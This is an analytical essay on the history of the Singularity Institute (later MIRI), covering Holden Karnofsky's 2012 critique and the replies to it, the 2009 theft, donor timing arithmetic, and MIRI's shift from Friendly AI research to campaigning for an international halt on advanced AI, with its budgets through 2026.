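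Helm replied that it was "a complete lie" to call the notes an interview with the Institute. Helm said that Karnofsky himself had picked Jasen Murray because both were from New York, and that Murray ran a student summer programme and knew nothing about the finances. Helm compared this to asking a random boy scout about the funding needs of the Boy Scouts of America, and guessed that no leader or board member had seen the notes before publication. A reader objected that Karnofsky had talked to something like a third of the organisation, while a single scout would be one in three million.

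Karnofsky then explained that he had asked Michael Vassar, the president, whom he should meet, and Vassar had put him in touch with Murray. Murray had reviewed the notes and asked him to show them to Vassar and to Amy Willey, the chief operating officer. Both had sent corrections, which Karnofsky had included. He offered to hold another conversation about funding and publish new notes. Helm, who had been in the job since September, thanked him and admitted he had been "uninformed about all those details". Carl Shulman also corrected Helm, who had quoted him as saying that GiveWell would have opposed eradicating smallpox. Shulman had only argued that the priors in Karnofsky's examples would have ruled out successes on that scale.

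Karnofsky was right about the interview, although it was out of date, as Muehlhauser pointed out when he joined the discussion, because the Institute had since published its strategic plan. But Murray's answer was probably accurate when he gave it, since it was still in the notes after the president and the chief operating officer corrected them. The Institute apparently did not know in early 2011 what it would do with much more money.

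### Karnofsky's criticisms and Muehlhauser's answers

In his post of May 2012, Karnofsky argued that he had to judge the competence of the Institute's staff as well as its plans, because the Institute was not repeating something that had worked before and a donor could not rely on past results. A LessWrong user reposted this part of the post as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique* so that it would get its own discussion. One reader thought it only summarised what regulars already believed. Another had often heard on LessWrong that donating was a good idea, and found the critique very persuasive. Muehlhauser answered each point in July with *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012).

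Karnofsky's first complaint was that the Institute wanted to raise awareness of AI risk but had never clearly answered his basic objections, including the one about tool AI. Muehlhauser agreed that its arguments were often vague, but pointed out that every critic had a different objection. Ray Kurzweil, for example, wanted to merge humans with AI, while the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber favoured machines that valued a certain kind of complexity. The variety of objections is a fair excuse for missing one, but not for being vague. Karnofsky later wrote, in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* conveyed much the same message as the Institute, but more clearly and carefully. The book was far better received, so the critique looks right on this point, although Bostrom's position at Oxford may also have helped the book's reception.

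Karnofsky also thought that an organisation making such important claims should have won more impressive endorsements. Supporters had cited Kurzweil and Peter Thiel, but after watching both speak at Summits, he suspected they disagreed with the Institute. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil seemed to think safety depended on transparency and strong institutions. Muehlhauser conceded most of this and said the Institute had not tried very hard to get endorsements. He was more impressed that the leading AI textbook discussed Friendly AI and the work of Yudkowsky and Omohundro. He was right, because textbook writers are better placed than an investor to judge a technical argument. Karnofsky had described the endorsements accurately, but he later gave up the conclusion he drew from them.

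Karnofsky's third criticism was that the Institute had too little feedback on its work. A business that makes a bad product soon loses customers, but a charity can carry on for years without finding out that its work is useless. He wanted the Institute to test itself by achieving things that outsiders would recognise, and complained that its published goals, such as "publish more papers", were too vague to measure. In 2011 staff had told him that they had little to show partly because they kept changing direction. Yudkowsky, for instance, had worked on a programming language called Flare before deciding that it was the wrong problem.

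Muehlhauser answered that commercial products would distract from the mission, and that nobody gets quick feedback on a forecast 30 years ahead. He weakened his case by noting that Oxford's FHI did the same kind of forecasting and still had many peer-reviewed publications and some major awards. His reply is stronger than the critique on products, since selling translation software would have shown little about whether the staff could do the mathematics of Friendly AI. But the Institute could have promised a certain number of papers by a set date without giving anything up, so the critique is stronger on goals.

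### How rational was the staff?

Karnofsky's most personal criticism was that the Institute's staff and supporters believed, without good evidence, that they were unusually rational. He had read and enjoyed most of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning. But he argued that the essays didn't show Yudkowsky was rational, just as good essays on basketball wouldn't show that their author could play. He looked instead for success, such as a profitable company, a prestigious award or a clear innovation. He worried that overconfident people would blame disagreement on their critics' poor reasoning and hire only people who already agreed with them.

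Muehlhauser replied that psychologists had found that rationality only weakly predicts success, and that anyone who wanted a more reliable route should inherit a billion dollars. Karnofsky thought it was a strong predictor among people as privileged as most of the Institute's supporters. Muehlhauser answered that the people studied were already privileged Westerners. The two may have meant different things by rationality. The tests in such studies mostly measure whether people avoid well-known biases, while Karnofsky was interested in whether they make good decisions.

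Muehlhauser conceded most of the criticism of the Institute's own decisions. He wrote that its staff, himself included, had often overestimated their own rationality, and that its leaders had often been "pretty irrational about organizational development". Elsewhere in the discussion, he said that when he became Executive Director and phoned the Institute's advisers, most of them told him that nobody there had ever asked them for advice. Many of the improvements he then made, such as tracking expenses and keeping a database of donors, came directly from a beginner's guide to running a charity. He also said that as an intern in April 2011 he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that people donate.

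One reader who had worked with several charities thought the Institute was normal, because small groups of enthusiasts often take years to learn how to run an organisation. This is a good defence of an ordinary charity, but it is weaker for the Institute because it was training other people to make better decisions.

The critique looks stronger on this question, but rationality involves several skills, and the same people could be right about a neglected danger and bad at accounting. In 2016 Karnofsky credited the wider community around the Institute with "genuine early insight" about AI. Yudkowsky had never claimed that he could manage an organisation.

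### The theft

In 2009 two people working for the Institute stole about $118,000, or 22% of that year's $541,080 budget. The money would have paid Anna Salamon's salary for more than three years. Karnofsky saw the theft as a major failure of hiring or financial controls, and complained that the Institute had not properly explained in public what had happened.

Muehlhauser accepted both complaints. He reported that the Institute had won court judgments ordering the two to repay everything, and had so far recovered several thousand dollars. It had also closed some of its bank accounts, and at least three staff members and an outside treasurer now checked the rest. These changes were sensible but late. A reader's friend who studied accounting said he would never give to a charity without an independent audit. The Institute had not yet had one, and Muehlhauser said it first needed a bookkeeper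 to put its records in order.

Yudkowsky added that the board had expected news of the theft to put off donors but reported it anyway, partly because it owed them honesty and partly to stop the thieves from moving on to other charities. The disclosure counts in the Institute's favour, since donors who punish disclosure give other charities a reason to keep quiet. But the critique was right about the controls, and the reply gave an explanation only after Karnofsky had publicly asked for one.

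### What should a donor expect of a charity with a broad mission?

Karnofsky's remaining criticism was that the Institute spent most of its time on things other than AI or the theory of Friendly AI. Muehlhauser's answer, that it had to build a movement before it could hire a team, was reasonable, but it changed what a donor was paying for. Karnofsky responded that the Institute might be trying to build a Friendly AI, develop a theory that others could use, or do whatever would reduce the risk. When a charity promises only a theory, a donor can look for competitors, agree on deadlines and see whether the theory appears. Almost any activity fits a promise to do whatever helps, so the donor has to trust the team's judgement and needs stronger evidence that the team is exceptional. Muehlhauser had offered the Sequences, the Harry Potter novel and the Summit as evidence. Karnofsky had enjoyed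 all three but did not think they were enough.

Wei Dai asked Karnofsky to describe an organisation that would pass this test, and to say how likely one was to appear within five or ten years if many of the Institute's donors held on to their money. These were the right questions, because a standard that no real group could meet would only be a reason never to give. But Karnofsky is still right that a charity should have a better record if it wants more freedom.

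MIRI still asks donors for this freedom. *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025) says that MIRI wants to try many unusual things, each with a small chance of working, "without exhaustive justification of each one". MIRI accepts that only one of two kinds of donor will agree. This openness is an improvement on 2012, because donors who want to check each project now know to give elsewhere.

### Give now, wait or give to someone else

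Karnofsky recommended that donors wait. He thought reducing the risk of global catastrophe was a promising cause, but he did not accept that people should support a weak organisation because it was the only one working on their cause. He suggested a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity where the donor gives the money immediately and recommends later which organisations should receive it. The donor could put "existential risk" in the fund's name so groups working on the problem would know the money was available.

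Muehlhauser objected that the charity running such a fund did not have to follow the donor's wishes. Karnofsky replied that large providers such as Vanguard, Schwab and Fidelity were unlikely to refuse, and that this was easy to test. Muehlhauser looked into it and agreed.

The harder question was what waiting would achieve. Suppose money in the fund grows by 5% a year after inflation, but each dollar does 10% less good with every year that passes, because AGI is closer and other donors have arrived. After five years, $10,000 has grown to about $12,760 but does only as much good as $7,540 would have done at the start. Waiting therefore does more good than giving now only if the donor expects to find something at least a third better than the Institute is now. If the donor has a one in four chance of finding a charity three times as good, and otherwise gives to an unchanged Institute, waiting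 does 13% more good. If the chance is one in ten, waiting does about 10% less good, and the two options are equal when the chance is about one in six.

The better charity could be the Institute itself, if it improved in the meantime, and Karnofsky argued that withholding money would encourage it to improve. Yudkowsky replied that the recent improvements would have been impossible if everyone had waited for them before donating. Muehlhauser publicly disagreed, pointing out that a strategic plan, monthly reports and staff worklogs had cost very little. Yudkowsky then clarified that donations had kept the Institute going until it found someone who could run it, and had let it risk paying Muehlhauser before anybody knew he would become director.

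Both were right, which makes the incentive argument weaker than Karnofsky suggested. The Institute had lacked good management more than money, but an organisation that runs out of money cannot reform, and the Institute's reserves would not have lasted a year. Karnofsky's advice was good for an individual donor only if enough others kept giving. One donor who kept back $10,000, or 2% of a $500,000 budget, would have done little damage, but if most donors had done the same, the Institute might not have survived to 2017.

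Muehlhauser argued that reforming the Institute was probably easier than starting a new organisation. It already had donors, staff and a community, and it had learned how to recruit for a cause that people confused with science fiction or apocalyptic religion. He admitted that it also had a bad reputation, which a new organisation would not have. If somebody started a more effective group that was just as flexible, he wrote, the Institute should probably close and try to pass its donors and best people on to that group.

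The main alternative for donors was FHI, which had concentrated on AI risk for the previous nine months and planned to continue for at least another year. FHI had published more research than the Institute and carried less risk of bad management. Bostrom thought the two organisations complemented each other. He said that if one was about to fail, donors should probably support that one, but that otherwise opinions would differ on which to choose.

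Muehlhauser agreed that FHI published more and had more credibility, but named three projects that the Institute could probably do better: the scholarly wiki, reaching young mathematicians in unusual ways, and writing up the open problems in Friendly AI. His argument depended on the Institute doing them, but it never built the wiki and was slow to write up the problems, so he was right mainly about recruitment. A donor in 2012 who wanted strategy research should have chosen FHI, while one who wanted to find mathematicians had more reason to choose the Institute.

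Donors who waited did have better opportunities later. By 2015 the Future of Life Institute, another charity, was distributing a gift from Elon Musk to AI safety researchers. But the attention that created these opportunities also made each donation less necessary, and Karnofsky wondered that year whether the field still needed help.

### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

By September 2016 Karnofsky, the Institute's best-known critic, was advocating work on AI risk and helping to fund it. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) describes how his views had changed, and he published a longer account alongside it.

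The main change concerned endorsements. In 2012 he had assumed that every important subject has experts, and that if the experts on AI did not support the Institute, they probably had strong arguments against it that they were not bothering to state. He guessed that the difference between tools and agents was one of these arguments. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI and came to think that most of their colleagues had no particular counterargument and were either uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious.

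Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore or attack *Superintelligence* when it came out in 2014. Instead, the book attracted a lot of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that giving machines the right values was a real problem. Karnofsky did not find the published criticisms convincing, and saw no AI researcher use his argument about tools. Reports from a conference on AI safety in early 2015 persuaded him that the hidden counterarguments did not exist. He concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the risks than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff.

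This undermines one of the strongest points in the 2012 critique. Experts' silence is good evidence against an idea only if they have examined it. A donor who counted their silence against an idea they hadn't examined would reject every field while it was new.

Karnofsky had also changed his mind about feedback. When his team looked at 100 claimed successes in the history of philanthropy, he was surprised by how many had happened without much feedback. He was impressed too by thinkers such as Jeremy Bentham, who argued for equal rights for women and the abolition of slavery largely from simple principles. This evidence is weaker because people remember the reformers who turned out to be right. Karnofsky knew of this problem but did not think it explained everything he had found.

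He changed his mind less about the organisation than about the cause. He wrote that MIRI had improved its operations and dealt with some of his criticisms, especially of its lack of focus, which implies he still thought those criticisms had been fair. In the same year, most of the technical reviewers his own organisation commissioned were unimpressed by MIRI's research. A donor could therefore agree with everything he now believed about AI risk and still prefer to fund another organisation.

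Karnofsky did not think he had been careless in 2012. He wrote that he had talked at length with the Institute's defenders and understood their reasoning, and that it took new evidence to change his mind. He acknowledged that his friends had also changed (he now shared a house with Nick Beckstead), but considered this a minor influence. He still thought feedback was very valuable and it was unwise to bet on an idea just because it seemed logical. He thought much of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as possible, still gave too little attention to feedback. For people with very little time to investigate, he still considered it "highly defensible" to give to GiveWell's top charities instead.

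## How did the Institute reorder its priorities after 2012?

At the start of 2013 Muehlhauser reviewed the four priorities of the August 2011 plan and judged that the Institute had done well on all of them. In MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013) he reported record fundraising and more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all earlier years combined, counting papers that were due that year but delayed. He also wrote that the staff had begun "tracking costs and predicted benefits for all major projects". They may therefore have had a private ranking, but they did not publish the predictions.

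On its web page *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Strategic Plan 2011*, MIRI later marked the plan obsolete and sent readers to its priorities for 2013. The staff had worked out these priorities between January and March with advice from more than 20 outsiders. In April, MIRI wrote that it had once done research, rationality training and the Summit, but now did only research.

### What MIRI cut in 2013

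| Activity | Plan for 2013 | MIRI's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical Friendly AI research | First priority | Comparative advantage; mathematicians take it up readily |
| Philosophical Friendly AI research | Less than mathematics | Hard to buy; slower to interest academics |
| Strategic research | A minority of the research budget | Valuable, but few people can do it well |
| Explanatory papers | Very little | Plenty already written; Bostrom's book on the way |
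| Public outreach | Much less | Doubtful marginal value; Oxford and Cambridge had more prestige |
| Hiring researchers | Perhaps none | Workshops were a cheaper way to learn what worked |

MIRI credited the Summit with bringing its mission to thousands of people, but doubted that more outreach would add much when FHI and a new centre at Cambridge could do the same work with the backing of a famous university. This was a sensible way to judge the value of an additional donation.

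The preference for mathematics over philosophy is harder to defend. Researchers could precisely state mathematical problems such as the Löbian obstacle, but not yet philosophical ones, such as how to work out what people would value if they knew more and thought longer. MIRI hoped that all the philosophical problems would eventually become mathematical. But being able to state a problem precisely doesn't make it important, and much of the danger might lie in problems that nobody can yet state precisely.

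In December 2012 the Institute told donors that qualified researchers were available if it could afford them. Four months later it wrote that it might not hire anyone, although it was still "somewhat funding limited". The change must have surprised some donors. The Institute preferred small workshops, which cost about $5,000 each, so the $20,000 it had granted to Rachael Briggs would have paid for four. The first workshop had four participants and produced real mathematics, so workshops were probably a better use of money than a salary.

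Strategic work continued. Shulman was to spend nearly all of 2013 on it, and MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) lists four papers written for journals, including one on how a race between AI teams might affect safety.

### The weakest step in the argument

Muehlhauser sketched the wider case for the new priority in MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013). Nick Beckstead, without necessarily endorsing the argument, suggested a way to put it in five steps:

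1. To a first approximation, the future of humanity is all that matters.
2. That future depends far more on how machine intelligence develops than on anything else.
3. There is therefore a very strong presumption in favour of any project that makes it develop better.
4. Friendly AI research is the most promising way to do that.
5. There is therefore a very strong presumption in favour of Friendly AI research.

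To illustrate the second step, Muehlhauser imagined sending a probe to colonise solar systems that will soon be too far away to reach. What people do on Earth would matter there only if it changed what the probe carries.

The first three steps favour work on AI over malaria nets, but they support a strategy paper or a conversation with Shane Legg as much as they support Friendly AI research. Only the fourth step ranks Friendly AI research above those other options, and Muehlhauser called it "the most dubious part of the argument, and the least explored". He listed strategic research, better forecasting and spreading rationality among the possible alternatives, and said that he and others would examine the objections in later posts. MIRI had therefore chosen its first priority without publishing the comparison that Kaj Sotala had asked for a year earlier.

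Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what the research was for. Yudkowsky usually spoke of MIRI, or a group much like it, building the Friendly AI, while Muehlhauser hoped this would not be necessary. They compromised when they revised the bylaws in early 2013, agreeing that MIRI would build a Friendly AI only "as necessary".

### The conversation of October 2013

Karnofsky called a meeting with MIRI that October because he often talked with Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford computer science graduate student, about how bad MIRI's strategy seemed. He said at the start that he didn't really know what MIRI was doing or why, according to Open Philanthropy's transcript, *A conversation about MIRI strategy*.

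Yudkowsky answered that civilisation was not dealing with the problem, so MIRI should "just go do it". Muehlhauser thought nobody else would make technical progress, and he still expected technical work to answer some strategic questions. Another of his reasons was that technical problems attracted cleverer people, who could then think about strategy too, and he was recruiting workshop participants to a reading group on the draft of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. His final reason was that other groups had taken over much of MIRI's earlier work.

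Steinhardt questioned whether safety had to be part of an AI's design from the beginning. The more technical safety work researchers do, he said, the later developers can add the results. Building safety in from the start takes less technical work, but somebody has to persuade developers much earlier. This was a good point against the 2013 priorities, because MIRI believed that safety had to come first in the design and had just cut its public outreach. Earlier in the meeting, Yudkowsky had told Karnofsky that he never had much hope of handing useful results to a random AGI project 30 years later. He wanted a community to do the research, and a project that took the danger far more seriously than any existing one. His position is consistent, but it makes the research much less valuable if somebody else builds AGI first.

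Steinhardt and Amodei also doubted that logic was the right foundation. Amodei imagined that within 10 or 20 years Google would develop a visual system as good as a human's, using statistical learning that nobody fully understood. He asked whether a Friendly AI could include it. Yudkowsky was happy to include it if it only formed beliefs and people understood the learning algorithm. He was much more nervous about using such methods to decide how an AI should rewrite itself. He said that drawing a thousand good balls from a barrel is strong evidence about the next ball from the same barrel, but a superintelligence would face conditions that no test had covered.

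All five participants approved MIRI's published summary of their disagreements (MIRI, 2014). Later events have favoured the critics on much of what was disputed. Steinhardt thought that logical approaches were unlikely to reach human-level AI. He and Amodei found a general question-answering system fairly plausible, while Yudkowsky thought one would be very hard to build. They also expected academics to understand a problem from a description in plain English, whereas Yudkowsky thought MIRI would have to solve 50% or 80% of it first. Amodei's later paper on concrete problems reached many researchers without first solving that much of them.

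Yudkowsky was closer to the truth on two other points. Steinhardt and Amodei thought it should not be too hard to examine a question-answering AI's internal state, but researchers still find this difficult. Steinhardt also expected AIs below human level to have little influence on how later ones were developed, which looks wrong now that developers use one model to help train the next.

In January 2014 Steinhardt suggested a different way of talking to researchers. He advised starting with badly engineered systems, pointing out that people increasingly rely on autonomous software, and asking how to avoid unacceptable errors (summarised in MIRI 2014). Muehlhauser had once drafted a paper along those lines, but said that some people were not excited by the approach. It was probably better for an audience that thought superintelligence was science fiction.

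Karnofsky met Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky again that month to discuss whether to treat existential risks separately from other global catastrophes. In Open Philanthropy's *01-16-2014 conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky* (2014), Karnofsky argued that any unprecedented disaster might end the growth that began with the Industrial Revolution, perhaps permanently. Yudkowsky replied that a 90% chance of losing the future is still 90 times worse than a 1% chance. They largely agreed about climate change, and both saw extinction as a small part of its danger. They disagreed about whether something new, such as a self-improving AI, would decide humanity's future. A donor who believed AI would do so had a reason to put it ahead of other catastrophes, but still had no way to choose between research and persuasion.

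### The option missing from the list

Neither the nine proposals of 2012 nor the priorities for 2013 included stopping or restricting the development of AI. In July 2012 a LessWrong reader noticed that Muehlhauser had treated managing AI risk and building a Friendly AI as the same thing, although many people believe that governments can ban dangerous research. Muehlhauser said he had not had space to discuss this, and gave a short argument:

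1. Nuclear weapons require rare material and heavy equipment, which governments can track to some degree. AI research requires only "a few computers".
2. It is very hard to tell whether a program is dangerous. Even a monitor on every computer would have to know what dangerous AI looked like before anybody had built one.
3. The financial, military and political incentives to build AGI are huge, and a worldwide ban would have to overcome all of them.

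He concluded that nobody could enforce a ban. The first step is the most important, because inspectors who can find the equipment don't have to read the code.

In his November guide to reducing AI risk, Muehlhauser listed a ban on AGI and on better hardware as an open question. Bill Joy had called for giving up the technology, and another writer had suggested that people stop making computers more powerful. Muehlhauser doubted that such views could prevail. He knew of no group campaigning for a ban or even for regulation, so a donor who wanted a ban would have had to start an organisation.

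One reader thought people on LessWrong should discuss what small groups could achieve rather than what governments should do, because they had no influence over governments. That was reasonable advice for a charity with a budget of $500,000. But whether a ban was feasible depended on how people would build AGI, and strategic research could have examined that question.

### MIRI changes its mind

By the end of 2020, MIRI's leaders had lost hope in their main research programme. In late 2021, Yudkowsky wrote that he did not see a way out "through hard work alone". MIRI turned to public communication in 2023. When it announced Malo Bourgon as its new chief executive, it described technical research as "no longer our top priority".

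Bourgon explained the change in a strategy update in January 2024. MIRI now had three objectives: an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, communication with a broad audience, and research. If governments would not agree to a halt, MIRI wanted them to at least prepare an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to stop dangerous projects later. In its communications strategy that May, MIRI said more bluntly that it aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide.

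MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gives two reasons. MIRI had become more pessimistic that anyone would learn to align AI in time, and relatively more hopeful about agreements between governments. Bourgon wrote that policy work seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to succeed. This comparison of plans by their chance of success is closer to a ranking than anything the Institute published in 2011 or 2012.

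Lisa, a colleague of Bourgon's at MIRI, disagreed in a note to the update. She argued that research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term. She wanted more experimental work, and expected technical arguments aimed at AI companies and government scientists to achieve more than philosophical ones aimed at the public. MIRI had used comparative advantage to justify research in 2013, when it thought others were better placed to do outreach, so it needed a good answer to her argument. Part of its answer was to build a governance research team, but Yudkowsky's ability to get public attention was probably a better answer.

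A reader of MIRI's newsletter that June (MIRI 2024) raised a different objection, arguing that a pause is useful because of what people do with the extra time, so MIRI should keep sponsoring the research it wanted them to do. The reader also wondered whether a charity that wanted to ban research into machine intelligence should still be called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

An example with invented numbers shows why the first objection matters. Suppose there is a 4% chance of a halt, and alignment research has a 50% chance of succeeding with one and a 1% chance without. Doubling the chance of a halt makes a good outcome about 2 percentage points more likely, while doubling the chance that research succeeds without a halt adds only about 1 point. But suppose nobody has kept working on alignment, so research during a halt has only a 10% chance of success. Doubling the chance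 of a halt then adds less than 0.4 points, and research becomes the better use of effort.

MIRI continued to support some alignment research, but Soares and Yudkowsky thought people should use the extra time to make themselves more intelligent, for example by running human minds on computers, and then leave alignment to their smarter successors. One reader asked whether donors should therefore fund that work now. Another replied that uploading a mind was many decades away and dangerous AI only a few years away.

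### Which premises had changed?

MIRI came to expect AGI much sooner. In 2013 Yudkowsky had used an AGI project 30 years in the future as his example. When most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll in autumn 2023, their median estimate of the time left was nine years. The mean was 14.6 because one person estimated 52. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of them more than they expected. Shorter timelines alone are not a reason to prefer policy to research, because they leave less time to negotiate a treaty as well as less time for a research programme that needs decades.

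The change in hardware is a better reason. The most advanced AI models now require huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, and large data centres to run them. Governments can track these more easily than a few ordinary computers. One critic, commenting on MIRI's published communications strategy, recalled that Yudkowsky used to expect a small group to write a self-improving AGI and had repeatedly played down the importance of computing power. If the critic is right, Muehlhauser's first step rested on a forecast that proved wrong.

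It could still come true later. If building a dangerous AI takes 100,000 advanced chips today and better methods halve that number every year, it would take only about 100 after ten years, which inspectors could easily miss. A halt that restricted only large data centres would become weaker over time, unless governments also slowed the research that lets developers train AI with fewer chips.

Muehlhauser's second step is still partly true, because nobody can reliably tell in advance which AI will be dangerous. Halting all advanced general-purpose models avoids some of this difficulty. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity*, Soares wants governments to stop the training of general-purpose AI but allow specialised work, such as cancer research and safer self-driving cars. Somebody would still have to decide which systems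 count as specialised.

Public attention had also grown. Yudkowsky's article in TIME calling for a worldwide moratorium had the magazine's highest traffic for a week. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended in 2023, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer asked the guests how likely AI was to cause a doomsday. In the October 2013 conversation, Karnofsky and Amodei had said it was relatively easy to get people to take useful action on safety, while Yudkowsky had said it was hard. MIRI's surprise at the public's response suggests he had been too pessimistic about getting people's attention, though not necessarily about getting them to act.

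The incentives described in the third step are still strong, but MIRI now has some evidence that they can be resisted. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development, and MIRI has collected statements by Chinese officials in favour of international governance. But supporting the option to pause does not commit anyone to using it. MIRI still believes, as it did in 2012, that a superhuman AI built without a much better understanding of its goals would probably be catastrophic. In late 2024, MIRI (2024) called an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments suspended the most advanced research.

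### The book, the treaty and the budget

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die, and that governments can still prevent this. According to *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, the book reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, and several members of Congress said it had influenced their thinking. Journalists were divided over the book. MIRI's governance team published a draft treaty alongside it and developed the draft into a fuller international agreement that November.

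The accounts show how far MIRI had moved. They divide its programme spending into research and outreach:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | $3.25 million | $1.76 million |
| Outreach | $1.76 million | $3.80 million |
| All spending, including administration | $6.48 million | $7.66 million |

Advertising alone rose from $250 to $350,309. Outreach, which MIRI had cut in 2013 because its marginal value was doubtful, now took half of all spending. The research figure overstates the work on alignment, because MIRI counts most of its governance work as research. MIRI's *Financial Statements* still describe its work as the study of "the mathematical underpinnings of intelligent behavior".

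MIRI expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, 16 times the Institute's budget in early 2011. It planned $3.2 million for outreach, $2.3 million for research and $2.6 million for operations. Its first fundraiser in six years raised just over $1.8 million, well short of its $6 million target even if a $1.6 million matching grant came on top of that. MIRI had wondered beforehand how many of its research donors would also support communication and policy. The result suggests that many did not, though MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) mentions some generous donations since then.

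MIRI's writers now publish daily news and commentary on the site AI StopWatch. They also cover subjects such as jobs and privacy, hoping that readers who come for these will take the long-term risks more seriously. The governance team had six papers accepted for a workshop at a major machine learning conference. It has also compared four ways governments might respond to AI and concluded that only a halt avoids an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. In October 2026, Soares put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than 50%.

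Michael Vassar, the Institute's former president, has come to oppose this kind of campaign. In *Michael Vassar Says Rationalists Are DOOMING the World*, he told Shapira that people trying to pause AI are "bad people", although he too thinks there is a substantial chance of doom by 2050.

In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a donor asked what MIRI had produced and what each project had cost. An employee replied that MIRI did publish some lists of its work, and that secrecy was not the reason it had no complete list with costs. MIRI has also acknowledged that it needs someone to measure which arguments and kinds of communication work. It hoped to fill that role, among others, in 2026, after spending $3.8 million on outreach the year before.
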